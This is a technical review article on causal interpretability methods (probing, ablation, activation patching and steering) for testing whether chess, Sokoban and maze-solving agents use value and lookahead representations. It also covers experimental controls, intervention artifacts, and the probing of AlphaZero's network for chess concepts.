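# Causal tests of value and lookahead representations in chess, Sokoban and maze-solving agents

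## The agents, and what value and lookahead mean in them

A neural network that plays a game takes a description of the current position and chooses an action, computing thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, along the way. Researchers can predict who will win from the activations of a strong chess network, and where the boxes will end up from those of a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Such predictions do not show that the network uses this information to choose an action, so researchers change the activations and check whether the choice changes.

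Results from chess give good reason to doubt that a network always uses the information that can be read from it. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program whose network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected puzzles with one clearly winning move, where the network's intermediate layers favoured that move but its final output favoured another. They used the network's win estimate to rate the position after each of the two moves. In 97% of these puzzles, the winning move got the higher rating even though the network's final output favoured the other.

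The two ratings in that comparison come from running the network twice more, once on each resulting position. In the run that produced the choice, the network received the position before the move and output a single rating for it. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show whether the network compared the two moves while choosing.

### Policy, state value and action value

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing: a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$ available in state $s$, where a state might be a chess position or a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese in it. The network computes a score $z_a$ for each action, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

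$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

A softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three moves into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Experimenters usually measure an intervention's effect on a probability $p$ as the change in its log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%, or from 90% to 67%.

The state value is the total reward an agent can expect from the present state onwards if it keeps following its policy:

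$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In chess the only reward comes at the end (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), so with no discounting $V$ is simply the expected result. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed as $a$. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy:

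$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose a player has two moves. One wins by force ($Q = 1$), and the policy plays it with probability 0.3. The other leads to a slightly worse position ($Q = -0.2$), and the policy plays it with probability 0.7. The state value is then $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-0.2) = 0.16$. Someone who reads 0.16 out of the network can tell that the player stands a little better, but not which move wins.

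If every score going into the softmax rises by the same amount $c$, the factor $e^c$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction and the probabilities don't change. Adding the state value to every score would therefore have no effect on how a network plays. A state value can affect the choice of move only in combination with something that differs between moves, for instance if the network favours quiet moves when ahead and risky ones when behind. Action values already differ between moves, but none of the agents described here has an output for them, so if the networks represent them, they do so only in internal activations.

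### The agents

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that starts from random play and learns by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes its network as a function $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$ that takes a position $s$ and returns move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$, which estimates the expected result. The network's policy head outputs $\mathbf{p}$ and its value head outputs $v$. Both heads read from a shared body, which does most of the computing.

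When AlphaZero plays a game, it chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a program that runs the network repeatedly. The search simulates many lines of play from the current position and stores the positions it reaches in a tree. At each step of a simulation, it favors moves with few visits, a high probability from the policy head and a high average value. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value head rates it, and the search includes that rating in the average values of the moves that led there. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the most visited move or picks a move with probability proportional to its visits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the policy head keeps the tree narrow and the value head keeps it shallow, because the search uses a rating instead of playing the line out to the end.

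All of that is ordinary code outside the network. The full program compares values by design, so we know without an experiment that value drives its choice. If a researcher removes the search, runs the network once and plays its top move, the value head's output is unused and the move comes from the policy head alone. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied the network without the search, as did the main experiments on Leela, so any search they could find would have to be inside the network.

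Training does link the two. The policy head learns to reproduce the share of visits that the tree search gave to each move, and those visits depended on ratings of later positions. A body that could compute in one run what the search finds in hundreds would do well at this task, which is a reason to expect some lookahead in such a network. However, a large enough stock of memorised patterns might also do fairly well.

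Leela re-implements AlphaZero's approach. The version in the causal experiments is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it processes each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) notes that this version learned from an earlier model's search results. It plays well even without search. A public bot that uses only a Leela policy network, slightly smaller than the one in the experiments, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans and far above most amateurs. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer Leela design that added over 100 Elo rating points and won tournaments against Stockfish, the usual champion among chess engines.

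Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle. The player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. For Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, it was a test of whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan. Their network is recurrent, meaning that it carries activations over from one step to the next, and it repeats its computation several times before each action. It solved 99% of test levels in the easiest of their three sets. The training was model-free reinforcement learning: the network had no simulator of the game to consult and no tree search to imitate, only rewards. After an action $a_t$, training changes the policy's weights in the direction

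$$\left(g_t - v(s_t)\right)\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the return that followed, estimated in practice. An action that turned out better than the value estimate becomes more likely, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely. The value estimate is a baseline that makes learning less noisy. Once training is over, the agent could discard the value output and act exactly as before.

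The maze policy comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). A mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, and the training is again model-free, with a policy and a value estimate learned together. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When it was later placed elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks and found that it goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. This makes the network useful to study, because the mouse's destination can differ from the cheese's location.

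### Why value turns up almost everywhere in a shared network

Training works backwards from errors. For AlphaZero the quantity to minimise is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a m_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the final result of the game, $m_a$ is the search probability of move $a$, based on its share of visits, and $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. The first term grows when the value head misjudges the result and the second when the policy head departs from the search; the third keeps the weights small. Corrections from the first two terms both pass back through the shared body. Training therefore shapes the body's layers to make the result of the game easier to predict, whether or not that helps in choosing a move.

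The heads are too small to evaluate a position by themselves. In the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues used, the value head reduces the 768 activations on each square to 32 and passes them all through a small network, so most of the evaluation has to happen in earlier layers. The result then spreads across layers and squares. Each layer of the AlphaZero network adds to the previous layer's activations, so information that appears early tends to remain available later. In the newer Leela design, the value head starts from an average over all 64 squares, so every square receives the same gradient from it during training.

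In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of a recent Leela network down into simpler features. They found one, in a late layer, that is active on every square of the board, including empty ones, when the predicted value is above 0.8 (on the scale from −1 to +1). Another does the same when the value is below −0.8. About 90% of the first feature's activations and 83% of the second's fit these descriptions.

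A policy network can hold information about state value even when it shares no body with the value estimate. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a set of arcade-style games, with the policy and the value estimate either on one body or in two separate networks. With the most common training method, the separate policy network held 37% more information about state value than the shared body did, even though it was never trained on value errors. They attribute this to the value estimate's role as a baseline, which steers the agent during training towards situations whose observations contain more information about value. The fraction of the available information that the policy network extracted did not change significantly.

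Garcin and colleagues also give an example in which the information needed to predict value doesn't help the agent choose an action. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To act perfectly, it needs to know whether the current part is defective, but the value of the situation for an agent that makes no mistakes depends on how many parts are left. Activations that held only the information needed to predict value would encode the number of remaining parts but not whether the current one is defective. In a shared body, the two kinds of information compete for capacity. If the value error dominates training, the body may become good at predicting rewards but support decisions poorly, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

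A trained agent can show the same split. Langosco and colleagues trained one on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Its policy learned to move right and its value estimate learned to depend on a location, so the two used different substitutes for the coin.

### Lookahead, search, plans and goals

Lookahead means computing something about a future move and using it to choose the present one. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White's only winning move is a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. This best sequence of moves for both players is called the principal variation. The Leela studies count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. Lookahead in this position would consist of activations that represent the rook move and raise the probability of the knight move. A network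 that computed the rook move but did not use it to choose the knight move would not be looking ahead in this sense.

Search requires more than lookahead, so even strong evidence for lookahead may not settle whether a network searches. To search, the network has to generate several alternatives, evaluate them and choose based on the evaluations. It would have to follow the knight line to its mate, follow at least one other line, and prefer the knight move because its line ends better. Jenner and colleagues looked for lookahead along a single line and did not test whether Leela compares lines, which they list as a limitation.

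A plan representation is a set of activations that encode which future actions the agent will take, and where. The clearest example comes from Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use the agent's activations to predict the direction in which it will next push a box off each square, or that it never will. Drawn as arrows, these predictions tend to join up into routes from boxes to targets. The arrows show the route, but not how good it is or whether the network considered another. Bush and colleagues therefore say an agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Guez and colleagues had judged planning by behaviour, such as whether the agent solves more levels when it gets extra time to compute, and an agent could pass that test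 without meeting Bush and colleagues' criteria.

The maze network has an example of a goal-location signal, which encodes where the goal is but not how good it would be to reach it. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid that coarsely maps the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found eleven in which the high activations are at the cheese's location and move when the cheese moves. Such a map could feed into a value estimate, or it could guide the mouse directly without one.

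### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ of the activations $h$, trained to predict some quantity, such as the result of the game. Probing doesn't change the network, so even a very accurate probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations. McGrath and colleagues say their own AlphaZero probes measure correlation, not causation. A quantity supported only by probe evidence is a decodable correlate.

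Ablation removes information, usually by setting an activation or a connection to zero. If the network's choice depends on that information, removing it should lower the probability of the chosen action, and by more than comparable ablations elsewhere in the network.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the same network computes on a different input, such as the same chess position with one extra pawn. If the probability of the original best move then drops sharply, the activation carried information about the original position that the choice depended on.

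Steering adds a chosen vector or number to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, to change behaviour in a way the researcher has predicted. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. Steering with a negative $\alpha$ can be close to ablation. For example, Lin and colleagues take $v$ to be one feature's own contribution to the activations and set $\alpha = -1$, which cancels that contribution.

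## Deciding in advance what would show that a signal drives choice

Nearly any change to a network's activations changes its output a little, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits the results afterwards. A test is more convincing if the researcher writes down beforehand which signal is being tested, how the agent's choice should change, and which result would count against the hypothesis. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for reviewing patching experiments, whose first step is to define the behaviour and the hypotheses.

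An experiment on an internal signal can produce four findings, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe can read the signal from the activations.
2. Removing the signal makes the agent's choice worse.
3. Changing the signal redirects the choice to an alternative that the researcher named beforehand.
4. The signal has a separate size for each alternative, and these sizes decide which alternative wins.

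Only the last finding shows a signal that works as an evaluation.

### A toy example

Suppose two networks each choose between the same two moves. Both networks hold a value for each move, 0.8 and 0.3, and a pattern score, 2 and 1, which measures how closely the move resembles good moves from training. Network 1 scores a move as 4 × its value, while Network 2 uses only the pattern score. A probe reads the values perfectly in both networks because both hold them.

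With two moves, the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores. In network 1 the scores are 3.2 and 1.2, so the first move gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. In network 2 the scores differ by 1, so the first move gets $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. When a researcher swaps the two moves' values inside each network, the first move's probability drops to 12% in network 1 but stays at 73% in network 2. This shows that the value in network 2 can be decoded and correlates with the choice but does not drive it.

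However, the swap doesn't show that network 1 compares the sizes of the values. Network 3 only checks whether each value is above 0.5, giving the move a score of 2 if it is and 0 otherwise, yet its probabilities are exactly the same as network 1's before and after the swap. The researcher has to try intermediate values to tell the two networks apart.

| Values of the two moves | Network 1 (4 × value) | Network 2 (pattern score) | Network 3 (value above 0.5) |
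|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 (original) | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| 0 and 0 (removed) | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.3 and 0.8 (swapped) | 12% | 73% | 12% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 69% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 40% | 73% | 50% |

*Probability of the first move*

Network 1 switches to the second move once that move's value passes 0.8. Network 3 distinguishes good moves from bad ones but can't rank two good ones. An agent that marks the move it plans to make would behave much like network 3. Changing the mark would change the agent's choice, but the mark carries no information about how good the move is.

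A signal can pass even the graded test without being an evaluation. The scores that enter the softmax determine, by definition, how likely the agent is to choose each move, so raising a move's score will always make that move more likely. An evaluation must also estimate how well things will go after the move, so a researcher who claims to have found one needs both a probe result that ties the signal's values to outcomes and an intervention showing that the sizes of those values rank the moves.

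### What each finding leaves open

A probe can succeed even though the network never uses the quantity. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe may detect something that is only correlated with the quantity, or later layers may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in trials where a language model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. A failed probe is weak evidence that a signal plays no role. In networks that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that flipped the answer when patched, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

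If removing a signal makes the choice worse, the network may have needed the signal, or the removal may have damaged something else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes earlier work as requiring a removal to be complete, leaving none of the targeted information behind, and selective, leaving other information alone. Improving one tends to worsen the other. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines them in one score using the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Otherwise, an intervention that did nothing would look good because it is perfectly selective.

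Redirection is harder to get by accident, because damage rarely produces one particular alternative. But an intervention can push the output towards that alternative without changing anything the network would normally compute from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested for this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They trained a language model to apply a sequence of operations and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. If the model computes from that representation, it should apply the next operation to the changed state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next operation, the answer changed to match. The equivalent for a game agent would be to rewrite its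 planned route and check whether it takes whichever step the new route requires from its current square.

Even a signal that ranks the alternatives doesn't show how the network computed the ranking, so it can't by itself distinguish search from a learned sense of which moves are good. The evidence also covers only the conditions of the experiment. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make this point with a language model's refusals. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can say that this intervention affects refusal on the tested prompts, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect carries over to new kinds of prompts.

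### Why one state value cannot rank moves

A state value added equally to every move's score cancels in the softmax. In network 1, for example, adding 0.5 to both values raises the scores to 5.2 and 3.2. The difference is still 2, so the first move's probability stays at 88%.

If steering a state value up or down doesn't change the choice, the network may ignore the value or add it to every option's score, and the result would be the same either way. If the choice changes, the value has a causal effect on it, but this doesn't show that the network compares the values of its options.

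To rank moves by value, a network has to hold several values at once, such as one for the position after each move. In chess, that value, seen from the side of the player who moved, is the move's action value. A researcher looking for an evaluation therefore needs to find a separate activation or direction for each move, then change one while leaving the others alone.

### Choosing the intervention

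The simplest way to remove a signal is to set its activation to zero (zero-ablation). But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. For a value, it may well have one. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, zero means a draw. If a researcher zeroes only the first move's value in network 1, that move's probability falls to 23% and the network now favours the second move. The intervention has replaced the network's information about the first move with false information, that the move leads to a draw.

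Mean-ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, and resampling replaces it with its value on another input picked at random. Both keep the activation closer to its usual values. But resampling from an unrelated chess position changes everything the activation encodes, so we can't tell from a drop in performance which piece of information mattered.

Patching from a paired input tests a narrower change, because the patch carries over only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. For chess, a good pair would be two positions that differ by a small change that spoils the winning line. If material and king safety also changed, the patch would carry those over too.

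How the researcher makes the second input can change the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares adding random noise to a prompt's key words with swapping those words for similar ones. In a test of factual recall, the effect of the most important layers looked two to five times as large with noise as with swapping. In another task, the two methods identified different components as important. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words because it still produces a normal prompt, and they found signs that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms.

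A patch can also go in either direction. Patching an activation from the altered position into the original tests whether it is necessary for the original choice, while patching from the original into the altered position tests whether it is sufficient to restore that choice. If a network plays a certain move when either its lookahead or a memorised pattern supports it, removing the lookahead alone changes nothing, but restoring it alone brings the move back. If the network needs both, removing either one loses the move, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss the lookahead in one of these networks.

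The main difficulty with steering is choosing the strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place interventions on a single scale, which applies to ablations as well. A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it is, −1 replaces it with its value on the paired input, and 0 puts it halfway between. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.3, a new value $v$ corresponds to the dose

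$$\lambda = \frac{v - 0.55}{0.25}$$

and zero-ablation is a dose of −2.2, well past the paired input. A researcher who reports only "we ablated it" has used some dose without knowing which one. Ahmad and colleagues measured the response of components in four language models at three doses, drew a line through the results and used it to predict the response at doses they had not yet tried. Between +1 and −1, the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off.

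Steering often requires vectors with magnitudes far outside this range. Shih and colleagues examined two cases in which a steering vector reliably changed a language model's answers. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference between the activations on the two kinds of prompt, and at natural size they had little effect. The natural difference at that layer evidently did not control the output, so we can learn little from the experiment about how the model uses such activations in an ordinary run.

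### Measuring the change

A change in log odds multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\Delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A drop of 1.88 in the log odds multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.15$. A move at 50% has odds of 1, which fall to 0.15, a probability of about 13%. The same drop takes a move from 90% to 58%, but from 99% to only 94%. An average drop can't be converted to an average probability this way. If every position starts at 50%, and an intervention has no effect in half of them and lowers the log odds by 3.76 in the other half, the average drop is 1.88 but the average probability falls to 26% rather than 13%.

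Log odds are the better unit for most purposes, because network components add to scores. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a move's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The raw score of one move is a poor measure by itself, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the move probabilities unchanged. The share of positions in which the top move changes is easy to understand and directly measures changes in play, but it misses effects that fall just short of changing the move.

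Log odds compare one move with all the others together, so they can't distinguish redirection from damage. A badly damaged network with 30 legal moves would give each about 3%, a large fall in log odds for the best move. If the intervention had redirected the choice, most of the lost probability would have gone to the alternative that the researcher named. Reporting the difference between the two moves' scores, $z_a - z_b = \log(p_a/p_b)$, helps, but a network that originally favoured $b$ will seem to shift towards $a$ if damage merely flattens its preferences. Researchers therefore need to report the probabilities of both moves as well.

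### Controls

Large changes disturb a network whatever their direction, so researchers can add a random vector of the same size as a control. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) ran this control at 109 combinations of settings for steering language models. The intended vectors moved behaviour by 0.124 on average, and the random ones by about 0.001. It also tested vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Both had almost no effect on the behaviour. But only one of the two models that Shih and colleagues steered responded selectively to the intended direction. The other also responded to several different non-random directions of the same size.

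A second control repeats the intervention at other locations. If patching an irrelevant square changes a chess network's choice just as much, the effect does not depend on the square where the signal was supposed to be. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite a similar finding in language models, where edits to a model's weights can change a fact whether or not the fact seems to be stored in those weights. They show that such an edit can work by creating a new route to the output.

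Repeating a test on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the result comes from the method or the architecture. Makelov and colleagues recall that a popular family of methods for explaining image classifiers produced explanations that did not depend on whether the classifier had been trained. The control matters for maze agents too, because a network whose layers keep the layout of the maze passes on some trace of where the cheese is, even with random weights. A probe might therefore find the goal in an agent that has learned nothing.

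An input-only probe receives the position but not the network's activations. If it predicts the quantity as well as a probe on the activations does, the activation probe's success is no evidence that the network has computed anything. In chess, for example, counting the pieces partly predicts the winner. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used such a baseline when looking for signs that a language model represents the path it did not take in a small text-based world. The test used pairs of worlds, and a prediction counted only if it was right in both. The probe on the model's activations was right in 2% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given only the text and the model's choice.

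Sion also noticed that when there are only two candidates, a probe can find the unchosen path by identifying the chosen one and eliminating it. The same problem would affect a probe for a chess network's second-best move in positions with only two serious candidates. Sion therefore built pairs of worlds with the same choice and candidates but different correct answers. A decoder that uses only the choice and the candidates must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can't be right more than half the time. The probe reached 52.1%, too close to 50% to count as a success. Sion concludes only that this probe didn't detect such representations, not that the model lacks them.

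### How interventions mislead

Most of the evidence on misleading interventions comes from language models, but the underlying problems can arise in any network.

An intervention can create combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary use. Suppose a pair of activations always stays within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first activation from an input that produces (1, 0) and the second from an input that produces (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods produce such activations in practice.

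They also built a small network to show how this can lead to a wrong conclusion. It sorts inputs into classes A and B, and one of its three hidden units is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the two classes' activations to the activations of a B input makes the network answer A, as predicted. For one of the two B inputs, however, that answer comes entirely from the normally inactive unit, so the intervention produces the predicted result through a route the network never uses on natural inputs. Not all unnatural activations cause this problem, since later layers may ignore the unnatural part.

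Makelov and colleagues found a more troubling version, in which a patch along a single direction activates a dormant pathway. Their smallest example takes a number $x$, computes three hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. The first activation varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two activations equally, changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Patching the third activation would give the same output. The patch along the combined direction works by using the difference in the disconnected first activation to make the dormant second one nonzero.

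The same thing seems to happen in a real model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off just as John is handing something over, GPT-2, an early language model, can supply "Mary" as the recipient. Makelov and colleagues patched in activations from the same sentence with the names in the other order, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching all the hidden activations of one block of the network increased the preference by 8%. Patching a single direction in the same block, which they had trained to produce the effect, reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that is disconnected from the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. As a check, they repeated the test at a location where the model does carry the information. There, the reduction was 140.7% with the full trained direction and 127.5% after they removed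 the disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. In the three-activation example, the test that Makelov and colleagues propose would also reject the third activation, which plainly carries the signal, because the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5 after the activation's disconnected part is removed. They add that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that changed answers are the wrong measure, because a component that removes about half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

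The objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't explain why one direction should have a large effect when the whole block has almost none. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved that, for small changes, the effects of patching the separate parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If the effects add up this way in the GPT-2 block, the rest of the block would offset the trained direction's effect by about 55 percentage points. In an ordinary run, both parts change together and their effects largely cancel, so the effect of the trained direction alone is a poor measure of what the block contributes.

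Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train such directions. Training that rewards a larger effect without limit finds directions that overshoot the natural effect. When they trained the direction to match the natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They therefore recommend comparing any learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training.

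Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on them. The obvious check, measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones, did worse than chance at identifying those interventions on one task. On the same task, when the planted pathways were of the easier-to-detect kind, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions using trained directions depended mostly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of a dormant pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task when the search excluded the most likely directions. The paper's test for dormant pathways can miss those whose individual units all stay within their normal range, so these figures may be too low. The danger seems greatest for directions trained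 to produce the effect that the researcher hopes to find, and smaller for a patch that copies a whole activation from a natural input.

Backup pathways cause the opposite error, making an important signal look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knock out one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect grows and partly makes up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70%, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) observed such compensation across several models and called it imperfect and noisy. Similarly, a game network without its lookahead signal might still find the move from a memorised pattern.

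Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They found components that always oppose the main signal but oppose it less as it weakens, so nothing needs to switch on after an ablation. Of the 81 components they examined downstream of the main signal, 52 behaved this way and another 16 reinforced the signal. On either account, a small drop after an ablation doesn't show that a signal is unimportant, but a large drop that survives the controls is still good evidence that the network needed it.

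Finally, the choice of cases can inflate a result. Researchers often keep only the inputs that a network already gets right, as Liu and Chen and Ahmad and colleagues did. This makes sense because removing a signal can't spoil a choice that was already wrong, but the effect size then applies only to those inputs. Testing a chess network on puzzles that can be won only through a long forced line may show that it can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

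Choosing the layer or strength with the largest effect and then reporting that effect on the same inputs adds further bias, because the largest effect is partly due to luck. Shih and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on one set of prompts and measuring on 64 new ones. Because they had picked settings where steering worked well, they present the experiment as a test of how steering works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds. Sion went further by registering the success criterion in advance and running the first probe only once, on data kept sealed until then. The probe did not meet the criterion, and Sion published that result.

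## Reading value and chess concepts from AlphaZero

Probing a network requires a list of quantities to look for. For chess, one source is Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation of a position by hand as a sum of terms, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues computed these terms for positions from human games, ran AlphaZero's network on the same positions without search, and tested how well its activations predicted each term. They used 93 quantities from Stockfish, since most terms come in several versions for the two sides and the phases of the game. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

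### How the probes worked

AlphaZero's network has 20 layers before it splits into the policy head and the value head. Each layer produces 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every quantity, every layer and many saved versions of the network, from random weights to the end of training. For most quantities, the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimise

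$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(w \cdot h_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $h_n$ stands for the layer's activations on position $n$ and $c_n$ is the quantity's true value there. The last term penalises the total size of the weights and drives most of them to zero, so the probe can draw on only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no quantities, the probe outputs a probability instead.

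Each probe was trained on up to 100,000 positions and tested on 30,000 others. Probes for numerical quantities are scored by $r^2$, the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

For Stockfish's total score, $r^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers in networks with at least 64,000 of the million training steps. Other quantities followed different patterns:

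| Quantity | What it measures | Probe results in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation | Above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, possible attacks on more valuable pieces | Best in an early layer, then a steep fall |
| Material | Piece values, adjusted for the position and the phase of the game | Less predictable from later layers |
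| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could mate at once if given the move | Rises through the whole network |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop | Low in every layer |

McGrath and colleagues think the network probably uses quantities like threats in intermediate steps, then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. This explanation fits the pattern, but a network might equally discard information it never needed.

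McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst 0.05% of the total-score probe's predictions, about 15 positions. In 12 of them the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't have to account for a queen that is about to be captured, because its search code follows exchanges of pieces to their end. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for such captures. The probe had learned to predict Stockfish's score, but the activations it relied on seem to be closer to AlphaZero's own estimate of the result.

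McGrath and colleagues conclude from the mate-threat probe that the network looks at least one move ahead. The probe suggests that the network computes what the opponent could do next, but lookahead in the sense used here also requires that this information affect the choice of move, which the probe can't show.

All these scores describe a position as a whole. Only one of McGrath and colleagues' findings looks like a signal that ranks moves. They also compressed each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, without telling the method what to look for. One pattern seems to mark the squares the player can move to, more strongly where the move is better, for example on the square of an undefended enemy queen. This interpretation comes from looking at plots, and they say such interpretations need quantitative tests, ideally with changes to the input. Researchers could also test it inside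 the network by weakening the pattern on the queen's square, strengthening it on another, and checking whether the network's preferred move changes to match.

### Predicting the value output

The probe results concern internal activations. McGrath and colleagues also ran a regression in which the activations play no part. It predicts the value head's output $v$ from facts about the position:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

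In one version, $c$ lists the differences between the two players' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights came close to the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. In another version, $c$ contains six Stockfish terms. Material began to predict the output at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed at about 32,000. Space had a small weight even late in training, and imbalance, which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces, contributed almost nothing.

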